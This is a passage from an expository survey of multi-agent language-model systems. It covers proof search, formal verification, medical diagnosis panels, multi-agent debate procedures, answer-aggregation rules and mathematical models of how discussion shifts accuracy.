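Danus's successor, Pharos, gives each worker harder tasks and no longer consults a second model for advice. Liu says that some of Danus's structure had begun to hold back stronger models. In September 2026, Pharos with GPT-6 Astra found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, an established result in algebraic geometry, in just under 20 hours. According to *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle* (2026), Pharos worked without human intervention, and two mathematicians then checked and rewrote the argument. GPT-6 Astra Pro had failed in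 an ordinary chat, even with expert guidance.

These are individual successes, and the comparison is between a chat and a program that ran for hours or days. A benchmark gives a better idea of the typical gain. In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. In this system, many model instances propose strategies, and others look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other instances then merge small random groups of proposals, with the objections attached, until one strategy remains.

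If that strategy is concrete enough, the system splits the proof into sections and writes and reviews each one separately. A final group of reviewers then reads the whole proof. One specific fatal flaw is enough to reject it, however many reviewers approve. A rejected proof goes back for repair, or the system looks for a new strategy.

| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 30.3% |
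| Gemini 3.1 DeepThink alone | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro alone | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Colosseum | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in Colosseum | 55.0% |
| Choice between the two Colosseum proofs | 71.0% |

A model with access to the published proofs did the grading. Colosseum added almost 24 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, but the resulting score differed by only two points from that of DeepThink, which Google designed to think for longer. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra computation that a single model could also use.

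The next large gain came from combining two models. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight critiques of Gemini 3.1 Pro's proof. The program submitted that proof if Flash judged it correct in at least five of them, and otherwise submitted Flash's own proof. When the program used Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal verifier to choose between the proofs, the score was 64.7%. Flash's critiques may have worked better because Flash was judging another model's proof, but having several critiques may also have helped.

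### Proof checkers and tests

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check a proof mechanically, replacing a reviewer's opinion. The author writes every definition and step in formal code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that Danus instead relies on a language model's judgment to accept claims. The two kinds of check can be used in sequence. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Rethlas writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and another agent translates it into Lean for checking.

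*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a similar division of labor, in which Gemini DeepThink wrote the original proof and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel guarantees the formal proof is correct, which neither model could do. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

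Programs are easier to test because most need no translation. Lin and colleagues ran Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 222 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, with and without a tool that runs the code. The tool tried each program on the public examples and on inputs the model had written, then reported any failures to the reviewers. Hidden tests decided the final score. Colosseum solved 213 problems without the tool and 218 with it. The gain was small because only nine problems were left to solve, but the tool cut that number to four.

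A tool helps only if it catches mistakes that the model makes. Feng and colleagues found that running Python code reduced Aletheia's calculation errors only slightly, because its underlying model, Gemini, already calculated well. Web search helped more, because the model had often cited papers that did not exist. Even with search, it still sometimes credited real papers with results they did not contain, and a reviewer can catch that mistake only by reading the paper.

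### Software teams and how they fail

Early systems that used language models to write software copied the structure of a company. In ChatDev (2023), instances of a model took roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester, and talked in pairs as the project moved from design to coding and testing. MetaGPT (2023) relied less on free conversation, and had a product manager, an architect and engineers pass one another structured documents such as requirements and designs. Anthropic's sample program for developers uses only a writer and a grader, but the grader reads the code without running it. Colosseum's Codeforces setup combines reviewers with test results.

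Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied run records from seven multi-agent systems, including ChatDev, to find out why such systems fail. They sorted the failures into 14 types and three categories. The table gives the shares that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports from more than 200 runs, with examples based on the definitions in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026).

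| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.77% | An instance departs from its task or role, or the system has no proper stopping rule |
| Misalignment between instances | 36.94% | The conversation restarts, drifts off the task, or an instance ignores what another wrote |
| Verification | 21.30% | The system checks its work too little, or checks it incorrectly |

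*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a later version of the dataset, in which a language model labeled 1,642 runs. The shares show which failures were common, but not whether one model working alone would have done better. Still, a single instance would avoid many failures in the second category because it has no partner to ignore. A better reviewer would mainly address the third category, which was the smallest.

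Many failures are unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must first choose team members and list them in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting mistakes caused 57% of the failures on a set of math problems and 53% on a set of exam questions. In these cases, the system never produced a final answer.

In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough to fix all these problems, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organization. The change from Danus to Pharos partly supports this. The developers had to redesign the organization to benefit from a stronger model, although they did so partly by removing components the model no longer needed.

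### Medical summaries and diagnosis

An early medical system, *DERA* (2023), uses two roles to summarize conversations between doctors and patients. The Decider writes a first draft, the Researcher points out discrepancies, and the Decider chooses what to change. Both instances have the full conversation in context, so the Researcher can check each statement against what the patient said. Physicians judged that the final summary contained all the medical information in 86% of cases, a higher share than for the first drafts. Because this compares only drafts and revisions, it doesn't show whether the dialogue was better than telling one instance to reread the conversation.

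Unlike a summarizer, which has all the information from the start, a doctor making a diagnosis has to decide what to find out. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The diagnostician, a person or a model, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions or order tests. A separate model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the diagnostician asks for it.

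Microsoft's system for this task, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.
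- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. It stops when its certainty passes a threshold. The table shows results with OpenAI's o3, including the average cost of tests and doctor's visits per case.

| Method | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
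| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with a final panel choosing | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a limit got about ten more cases right than o3 alone. That difference was not statistically significant, but the drop in cost was. The accuracy gain from using several panels was also significant, but that method combines independent attempts, and Nori and colleagues did not compare it with several attempts by o3 alone. Across all the models they tested, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, with the largest gains for weaker models.

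One case shows how the panel could save money. A patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility that something in the hospital had poisoned the patient. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

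Dr. Challenger, much like a reviewer of proofs, has only an opinion about whether the leading diagnosis is right. But the panel can get new evidence by asking a question or ordering a test based on that opinion. Other reviewers could also propose checks that would settle their objections, as Colosseum's reviewers do when they look for counterexamples.

It is unclear how much the five roles matter. Nori and colleagues do not report results with individual roles removed, and they gave o3 alone a prompt of only a few lines. They told it to order tests and ask enough questions to reach a diagnosis, but didn't mention cost or ask for a list of competing diagnoses. A single instance with the panel's advice in its prompt might have achieved much of the same savings.

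Microsoft published newer results in *Science* on October 22, 2026. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 22% for general physicians without reference materials and 36% for those with them. On emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%. The study did not include the specialists or teams who would handle many of the journal cases in practice.

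The comparison with physicians also provides little evidence about the panel's value. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the panel adding to it. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

All of these cases were simulations and, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), did not establish how patients would fare. In the 2025 version, the gatekeeper invented plausible results for tests missing from the case file. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight as potentially problematic, but an invented result can't reveal anything unexpected about a patient. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

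## How models debate and how a final answer is chosen

In MAI-DxO's panel, one model plays all five doctors, who work on a shared diagnosis. In multi-agent debate, the participants are separate instances, and each usually starts with its own answer. They may still disagree at the end, so the procedure needs a rule for choosing the final answer.

### Debate between equals

In the method that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, every instance runs on the same model with the same prompts:

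1. Each instance answers the question alone and shows its reasoning.
2. The harness shows each instance what the others wrote and asks for an updated answer.
3. The harness repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If the instances still disagree, the program takes the most common answer.

If x is the question and a_i(t) is what instance i writes in round t, then

a_i(1) = M(x)
a_i(t + 1) = M(x, a_i(t), and a_j(t) for every other instance j)

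Most of the experiments used three instances and two rounds. The instances answer independently in the first round and revise once in the second, so the debate takes six calls. The procedure is closer to comparing notes than to a formal debate. The arithmetic prompt, for example, contains the instruction to use the other instances' opinions "carefully as additional advice", and the prompts include no instructions to attack other answers or defend one's own.

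Suppose three instances have to work out 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, which is 160, and each makes a different mistake:

| Instance | 14 × 15 | 3 × 26 | Other mistake | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 68 | None | 170 |
| B | 200 | 78 | None | 150 |
| C | 210 | 78 | Leaves out the 8 | 152 |

A vote at this point would be useless because the three answers are all different and all wrong. In the second round, A reads that B and C both have 78 for 3 × 26, checks its own figure and corrects it. B corrects its figure for 14 × 15 in the same way, and C corrects its starting number after reading that the others started from 8. All three now answer 160. If C had not corrected its mistake, a vote would still have chosen 160 by two to one.

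When Du and colleagues gave this sum to three instances of ChatGPT, the first answers were 236, −214 and 210, and all three then changed to 160. On another sum, the instances changed three wrong answers to −293, −293 and 19, and the majority answer was correct.

In the invented example, the instances could correct one another only because the harness shared their reasoning. When Du and colleagues shared only the final answers, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5% on arithmetic and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The 63.0% on MMLU was no better than a single instance scored.

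The table below shows the main results from an early-2023 version of ChatGPT. The last row is a chess engine's rating of the chosen moves, and the other rows are percentages.

| Task | One answer | One answer and a self-check | Vote over six answers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with six numbers | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
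| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |
| Choosing a good chess move | 91.4 | 102.1 | 105.2 | 122.9 |

Debate beat voting by four questions on a GSM8K test of only 100 questions. It led by five and eight questions in two further samples of 100, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Later studies, however, have disputed debate's advantage.

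A program can't take a vote on biographies, but the instances can still compare the facts in them. In one case, an instance wrote that the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born in Spain, and the other wrote that he was born in Havana. Both then settled on Cuba and credited "further research", although neither had a search tool. An instance's explanation for changing its answer is therefore unreliable.

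### Debate with assigned sides

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, argue for a more combative procedure. They claim that once a model has settled on an answer, reflecting on it produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong, a problem they call "degeneration of thought". In their test, a model reflecting on its answer for five rounds rarely contradicted what it had written in the previous round, while debaters did so much more often.

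The procedure has two debaters and a judge, usually all instances of the same model. The affirmative side answers first. The negative side is prompted to disagree and give its own reasons and answer. Each debater reads the whole debate so far before writing. After every round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution, and stops it if so. If the debate is still going after three rounds, the judge extracts an answer from the full transcript.

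One test question was how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, because the small circle makes one turn by traveling around the large one, in addition to the three given by the ratio of the circumferences. A single model gave the tempting answer of three, and reflection made it more confident. In the debate, the negative side objected that three left out the extra turn, and the judge chose four.

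On 200 such counterintuitive questions, GPT-3.5 was right 26.0% of the time alone, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 alone was right 51.0% of the time. Debate also improved GPT-3.5's translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences, and human raters scored the improved translations slightly above GPT-4's. For example, GPT-4 literally translated a sentence about "eating up" an enemy division, while GPT-3.5 with debate used "eliminate".

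Liang and colleagues chose both tasks because the obvious answer is often wrong, which is when an instruction to disagree is most useful. If the first answer is usually right, the negative side usually has to argue for a wrong one. When Du and colleagues tested this procedure on their own tasks, it scored 51.5% on arithmetic, 61.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MMLU, well below the scores for a single answer on all three.

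Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, found the same pattern with a 7-billion-parameter Pangu model that answered without extended thinking:

| Task | One answer | Debate between equals | Debate with assigned sides | One critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (math) | 61.7 | 62.1 | 48.4 | 67.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 86.9 | 90.3 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
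| HumanEval (programming) | 84.2 | 85.4 | 78.7 | 89.0 |

In Li and colleagues' tests, a single round of critique and revision beat both debate between equals and debate with assigned sides. On ARC-Challenge, where they compared token use, it also used far fewer tokens. With thinking turned on, debate between equals added 1.5 points on ARC-Challenge, while critique and revision lowered the HumanEval score by 4.3 points. They did not test debate with assigned sides in that mode.

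Debate seems to work better when the disagreement is moderate. Liang and colleagues got worse translations when they told the debaters to disagree on every point. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate* that debaters with different personas often still use the same method of reasoning.

### Four ways to choose

A majority vote is the cheapest way to choose, because a program can count the answers without calling a model again. Some systems give more weight to confident instances, and return the answer a with the highest total

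S(a) = the sum of the weights w_i of all instances i that answered a.

On the tablet question, two instances that answer "4 pm on Thursday" with weights of 0.4 each would lose to one that answers "8 am" with a weight of 0.9. Meaningful weights are hard to get. Du and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed high confidence in nearly every answer. ReConcile, which van Duijn and colleagues describe as a round table of different models, adjusts the stated confidence to correct for this. According to Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), the adjusted weights did slightly better than unadjusted weights or a plain vote.

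A consensus rule keeps the debate going until enough instances accept the same answer. This gives the instances a chance to find mistakes, but they may also agree too easily. In four of Du and colleagues' tasks, about 89 to 96% of debates ended in agreement, although many of the answers agreed on were wrong. The instances may also never agree, so most systems limit the number of rounds.

A judge can choose a minority answer if the argument for it is better, but the result then depends on one model's biases. Tillmann describes a study in which a judge did better than a vote on questions the debate had left unresolved. In another study, GPT-4 judged two sets of 200 debates between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It chose the GPT-4 debater's answer 136 times when that debater argued the negative side and 120 times when it argued the affirmative. Liang and colleagues interpret this as favoritism, but GPT-4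 was the stronger model and may simply have given better answers. In their translation tests, the debaters mattered more than the judge. Strong debaters with a weak judge received an average human rating of 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for weak debaters with a strong judge.

The last option is for one model to read all the answers and write a synthesis, as in Mixture-of-Agents, where models build on one another's answers in layers. This suits essays and reports, which a program can't tally like votes, and it can combine the correct parts of several drafts. But no other instance has checked the synthesis, which may drop a correct point or add a mistake.

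When a question has a right answer, the best decision rule is the one that is right most often, and researchers can look for it by experiment. Tillmann argues that no decision rule can be optimal, citing Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem shows that no rule can combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. Those conditions are about treating people's preferences fairly, so the theorem doesn't rule out a most accurate rule.

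### Voting and consensus compared

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules for choosing the final answer, using three instances of Llama 3, each with an expert persona that the model had written. Three rules required consensus, from a simple majority to unanimity. Each instance stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended once enough of them agreed. The other four rules used a vote after three rounds of discussion. Depending on the rule, each instance chose one answer, ranked them all, divided points among them or approved as many as it liked.

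Approval voting worked badly because the instances approved almost everything. On MMLU, 59% of the debates that used it hit the five-round limit without a decision. The table gives averages for the other three kinds of vote, the three consensus rules, and a single step-by-step answer.

| Task | 8B, one answer | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, one answer | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
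| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

The first three tasks mainly test knowledge. The others test reasoning. SQuAD has questions about a text, StrategyQA needs several steps of inference, and MuSR consists of murder mysteries. With the smaller model, consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on the knowledge tasks, and voting beat consensus by 13.2 points on the reasoning tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend consensus for knowledge and voting for reasoning.

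These averages overstate the support for the advice about reasoning. Two thirds of voting's advantage came from MuSR, where the 8B model failed to follow the prompt both when it answered alone and under consensus. The 70B model followed it, and consensus then scored slightly higher than voting. On StrategyQA, the two kinds of rule scored almost the same. Only the SQuAD gap remained with the 70B model, and even there, consensus had done better in the 8B tests when the text did not contain an answer. The 70B model's single answer also beat both averages on four of the six tasks.

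The comparison also doesn't isolate the decision rule, because debates that ended in a vote lasted 3.38 rounds on average and those that ended in consensus lasted 1.42. In the standard setup, one instance wrote the first draft and the others responded. Under majority consensus, 80% of the MMLU debates ended in the first round, so many of the group's decisions were the first instance's answer, approved by the others.

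Kaesberg and colleagues tested two ways to reduce this problem on StrategyQA with the 8B model. Having every instance write its own first draft raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. The gain was 7.4 points when the instances also skipped discussion and saw only one another's solutions after each round, which is close to the method of Du and colleagues.

### Who reads what, and for how long

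A harness can pass on every message or only some of them. If all n instances read all the others' messages, they read n(n − 1) messages per round, or 72 for nine instances. If each reads only two neighbors' messages, the total falls to 18. The harness can also divide the nine into three groups, whose members read one another's messages in full and one summary from each of the other groups, for a total of 18 messages and 18 summaries. GroupDebate, one of the systems in Tillmann's review, uses summaries this way. In other designs, each instance reads only the previous speaker's message, or all messages go through a moderator.

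Models that read less of each other's messages don't necessarily become less accurate. When Du and colleagues replaced the full messages with a summary, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.0% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 73.0% on MMLU, but with 100 questions each, these differences are too small to mean much. Kaesberg and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the pattern of communication had little effect on results. The main benefit of sparser communication is probably that it takes less computation, which makes larger groups possible. Tillmann describes a system with over a thousand instances that strictly limits how much history each one passes on. Each doubling of the number of instances improved its performance by about the same amount.

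Debate often stops improving answers after a few rounds. On arithmetic, Du and colleagues saw improvement up to the fourth round and little change after it. Most of the studies in Tillmann's review that tested longer debates found that accuracy peaked or leveled off between the second and fifth rounds. Kaesberg and colleagues found a slight downward trend over ten rounds on StrategyQA, although accuracy jumped in the last one. In the same study, letting model instances challenge the final answer and propose a replacement did not improve results.

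One explanation is that the instances drift from the question as the conversation gets longer. Another is that easy questions need no further discussion. Liang and colleagues' judge usually ended the debate after one round, and forcing the debates to continue made the translations worse. A harness can also let individual instances leave early. In one method Tillmann describes, an instance drops out once it has given the same answer twice.

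### Debating only when it seems necessary

A system can save more computation by skipping the debate when the first answers look reliable. Some systems debate only if the independent answers differ, while others, such as DOWN ("Debate Only When Necessary"), debate only if the model's confidence is low.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested the first approach in May 2026. They sampled three answers to each of 300 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the votes,

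H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the three samples that gave answer a. H is 0 if all three agree, 0.92 if two agree and 1.58 if all differ. The program started a debate only if H was above 1, which means that all three answers were different. Two instances then debated for three rounds and a moderator gave the verdict, for a total of seven calls.

With Llama 3.1 8B, this rule scored 45.0%, compared with 40.3% for always voting and 43.7% for always debating. With Ministral 3 8B, it scored 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for voting and 47.0% for debating. The gains over the better fixed method, 1.3 and 1.7 points, were not statistically significant. Llama debated about a quarter of the questions, so it averaged about 4.7 calls per question instead of seven.

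The Llama results show where the gain came from. The table compares debate with the vote, using counts that follow from the reported figures.

| First three answers | Questions | Wrong votes that debate fixed | Right votes that debate broke | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 of 61 | 18 of 66 | −1 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 of 56 | 17 of 43 | −3 |
| All different | 74 | 16 of 62 | 2 of 12 | +14 |

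Debate fixed about a quarter of the wrong answers in every row, so it was no better at finding mistakes when the answers differed. Disagreement mostly identified questions on which debate had few right answers to lose. For Ministral, the share fixed was also similar across the rows, at roughly 15 to 20%, although its net gain when all three answers differed was only five questions.

The rule also misses most of the questions that a debate would fix. For Llama, at least two samples agreed on 31 of these 47 questions. The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but only 17 were. A program that always chose correctly between voting and debate would have scored 56.0%, 11 percentage points more than the rule.

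Hu and colleagues looked for a way to find the unanimous mistakes with little computation. They showed Llama each of its 127 unanimous answers, asked for one reason the answer might be wrong, and told it to either change the answer or keep it. Llama changed all 127, including the 66 that were right. The suggestion of a mistake may have caused this, or the wording of the prompt may have steered Llama toward changing. Either way, its responses were no use for deciding when to start a debate.

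## When discussion moves answers toward the truth

A discussion, like a round of review, can correct wrong answers, but it can also introduce errors into correct ones. In a discussion, however, every instance may change its answer in every round.

### A simple model of one round

Let p be the chance that an instance's answer is right before a round. During the round, a wrong answer becomes right with probability a, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability b. The expected change in accuracy is

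change in p = (1 − p)a − pb

The change is zero when p equals a/(a + b), positive when p is lower and negative when p is higher. If a and b stay the same, each round closes a fraction a + b of the gap between p and a/(a + b), so accuracy tends toward that value from any starting point.

Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.1. The limit is then two thirds:

| Accuracy at the start | After one round | After two | After ten |
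|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 58.5% | 66.2% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 73.2% | 67.0% |

The group that starts with 80% of its answers right gets worse, even though a wrong answer is twice as likely to change as a right one. It has four right answers for every wrong one, so more right answers change than wrong ones.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves this result under two conditions. First, a + b must be more than 0 and at most 1. Second, both chances must stay the same however many peers are right. The second condition is unrealistic, because an instance is more likely to correct itself when four peers have the right answer than when all four share its mistake. In the Llama 3.1 8B debates on questions that combine several passages, debate turned a correct vote into a wrong one 27% of the time when the first three answers agreed and 40% of the time when only two did. The mathematical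 model is therefore better for understanding why a debate helped or hurt than for predicting the tenth round.

It also shows why an outside check is valuable. Suppose a program tests every proposed change and accepts 95% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. Then a falls only from 0.2 to 0.19, but b falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the limit rises from 67% to 95%. The group that started at 80% rises to 83% in the first round.

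### Why the average might not move at all

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that debate alone does not change expected accuracy. In their mathematical model, each instance assigns a weight to every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the instance draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then draws its answer from those probabilities.) After reading a round of messages, the instance adds one to an answer's weight for each message that gave that answer, including its own.

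Suppose five instances each give a weight of 3 to the right answer and 2 to a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If four of the five messages are right, the weights become 7 and 3, and the chance of a right answer rises to 70%. If only two are right, the weights become 5 and 5, and the chance falls to 50%. On average three are right, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the chance stays at 60%.

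In general, if the weights add up to S and c of the n messages are right, the new chance is (Sp + c)/(S + n). Since c averages np, the expected value is (Sp + np)/(S + n), which is p. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. It may rise or fall, but its expected next value always equals its present value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

This calculation applies only if the instances start with the same weights and all read the same messages. They must also count the messages and ignore the reasoning in them, so that a right answer has no more influence than a wrong one. The result depends mostly on this last condition. An instance that redoes a multiplication after noticing that two peers got a different figure is doing more than counting. The theorem describes what happens if debate is only counting, and experiments are needed to find out how close real debates come to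 that.

Choi and colleagues found that a vote on the first answers usually did as well as a full debate, which supports their account. But Qwen2.5 7B's arithmetic score fell from 81.4% for a single answer to 67.0% after three rounds of debate, a bigger drop than a balanced process would likely produce. Their changes meant to preserve correct answers from round to round improved on standard debate.

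The two models make different assumptions about a and b. If every instance copies a randomly chosen member of the group, then a equals p and b equals 1 − p. Gains and losses are then both p(1 − p) and cancel out at any level of accuracy, so the group doesn't tend toward any particular level.

Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even if the average accuracy of the individual answers stays the same. Five independent instances that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they copy one another at random until they all agree, each is still right 60% of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls to 60% because it counts one answer five times. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi observed something similar with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro. After three rounds of debate, the copies were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4%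 when they answered independently.

### Why similar instances settle on the majority's answer

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give a different account, in which messages do more than add to a count. They assume that a model first infers an underlying idea, or "concept", from its context and then writes an answer that expresses it. If x is the question, z₁ to z_n are the messages from the previous round and θ is a concept, the chance that an instance next writes z is proportional to

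Σ_θ P(z | θ) · P(x | θ) · P(θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(z_n | θ)

Without the messages, this would be the instance's answer. Each message then multiplies the weight of the concepts that would make someone likely to write that message.

On the tablet question, the correct concept might be "ten tablets have nine gaps" and the wrong one "ten tablets have ten gaps". Suppose an instance working alone assigns 60% probability to the correct concept and 40% to the wrong one. It then reads four messages that give the answer 4 pm on Thursday, each three times as likely under the wrong concept, and one that gives 8 am, three times as likely under the correct one. The odds in favor of the wrong concept become (40/60) × 3⁴ ÷ 3, or 18 to 1, so an instance that would probably have been right alone is now about 95% likely to follow the majority.

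The multiplication treats five messages as five independent pieces of evidence. If they come from copies of one model that all make the same mistake, they are closer to one piece of evidence repeated. Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of identical instances grows, the chance that another round changes their most likely concept goes to zero. They also prove that enough similar messages will outweigh everything else in the context, including the question. Expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more of the models share a misconception.

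In this model, unlike Choi and colleagues', a good argument from the minority can still persuade the instance. Suppose the one correct message lists all ten tablets with their times and is 100 times as likely under the right concept as under the wrong one. The odds in favor of the wrong concept are then (40/60) × 81 ÷ 100, or about 0.5 to 1, so the minority will probably persuade the instance. However, a large enough majority will outweigh an argument of any fixed strength.

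If instances mostly follow the majority, their individual scores can improve without the group gaining anything. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, four of five instances are right on 70 and only one of five is right on the other 30. Before a debate, the average instance scores 62% and a majority vote scores 70%. If every instance joins the majority during the debate, each one's score rises to 70%, which is no better than the earlier vote.

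Estornell and Liu propose three ways to weaken this pull. The harness can pass on only the messages that differ most from one another, pass on only those most relevant to the question, or have a model look for misconceptions in the messages and refute them. They report that these changes improved debate on four benchmarks with GPT, Llama and Mistral models. Keeping the most varied messages helps when the majority is wrong, but it also makes unusual mistakes more prominent when the majority is right.

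### Saying "I agree" without changing an answer

The theories describe the instances' answers, but instances also state how much they agree with one another. Qian measured both answers and stated agreement on 50 multiple-choice questions about political and social issues, none of which had a correct answer. Two or three instances first answered alone and then replied to one another. In every reply, an instance rated its agreement with the message it was answering and gave its current choice. The harness prompted each instance to be friendly and seek common ground, to be neutral, or to be hostile and test the other's position.

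These instructions strongly affected what the instances said. Depending on the team, instances reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5 to 19.3% of hostile ones. A judge model that saw neither the ratings nor the tone instructions mostly confirmed the ratings from the text. Yet Qian found that 92.2 to 96.6% of the instances' last choices matched their first. This held for copies of one model, three GPT-5.6 models, and a team with one model from each of three families.

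In debates between two instances, they rarely changed their choice, but were much more likely to do so when they strongly agreed with a peer's mild objection. Instances that strongly agreed switched every time in the same-model and same-family pairs and 55% of the time in the mixed pairs, while those that mildly disagreed switched at most 3.1% of the time. After an objection, Qwen3.8 27B usually kept its choice, but in 46 of 55 cases its most likely rating of its earlier reasoning dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree".

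The study can't show whether debate makes answers more accurate, because keeping an opinion isn't a mistake. It does show that reported agreement is a poor measure of whether the instances have reached a common answer. A polite role prompt could trigger a consensus rule that relies on such reports even if no instance has changed its position, so a harness should compare the answers themselves.

### Following the group

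Conformity means changing an answer because others hold a different one, rather than because of their evidence. The clearest way to test for it is to provide no evidence. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment with simulated groups drawn from ten Claude, GPT and Llama models. Each instance started with one of two arbitrary options. The instances then took turns seeing all the others' current choices and choosing again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. Most models tended to pick the more popular option.

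This is compatible with Qian's results because the situations were very different. Qian's instances had already written an opinion and defended it, while these had no reason to prefer one option and no record of having chosen one. Following the majority is also sensible when the options are equally good, but on a question with a right answer, it is sensible only if the others are more likely to be right.

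*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tests this more directly. A model answered a question, read simulated answers from peers, and then gave a final answer. The researchers varied how many peers agreed and whether they were labeled as authorities. Peers led models away from correct answers more easily than they corrected wrong ones. A real group may still gain from discussion, though, if most instances are right most of the time, because an instance with a wrong answer will then see more right answers than wrong ones.

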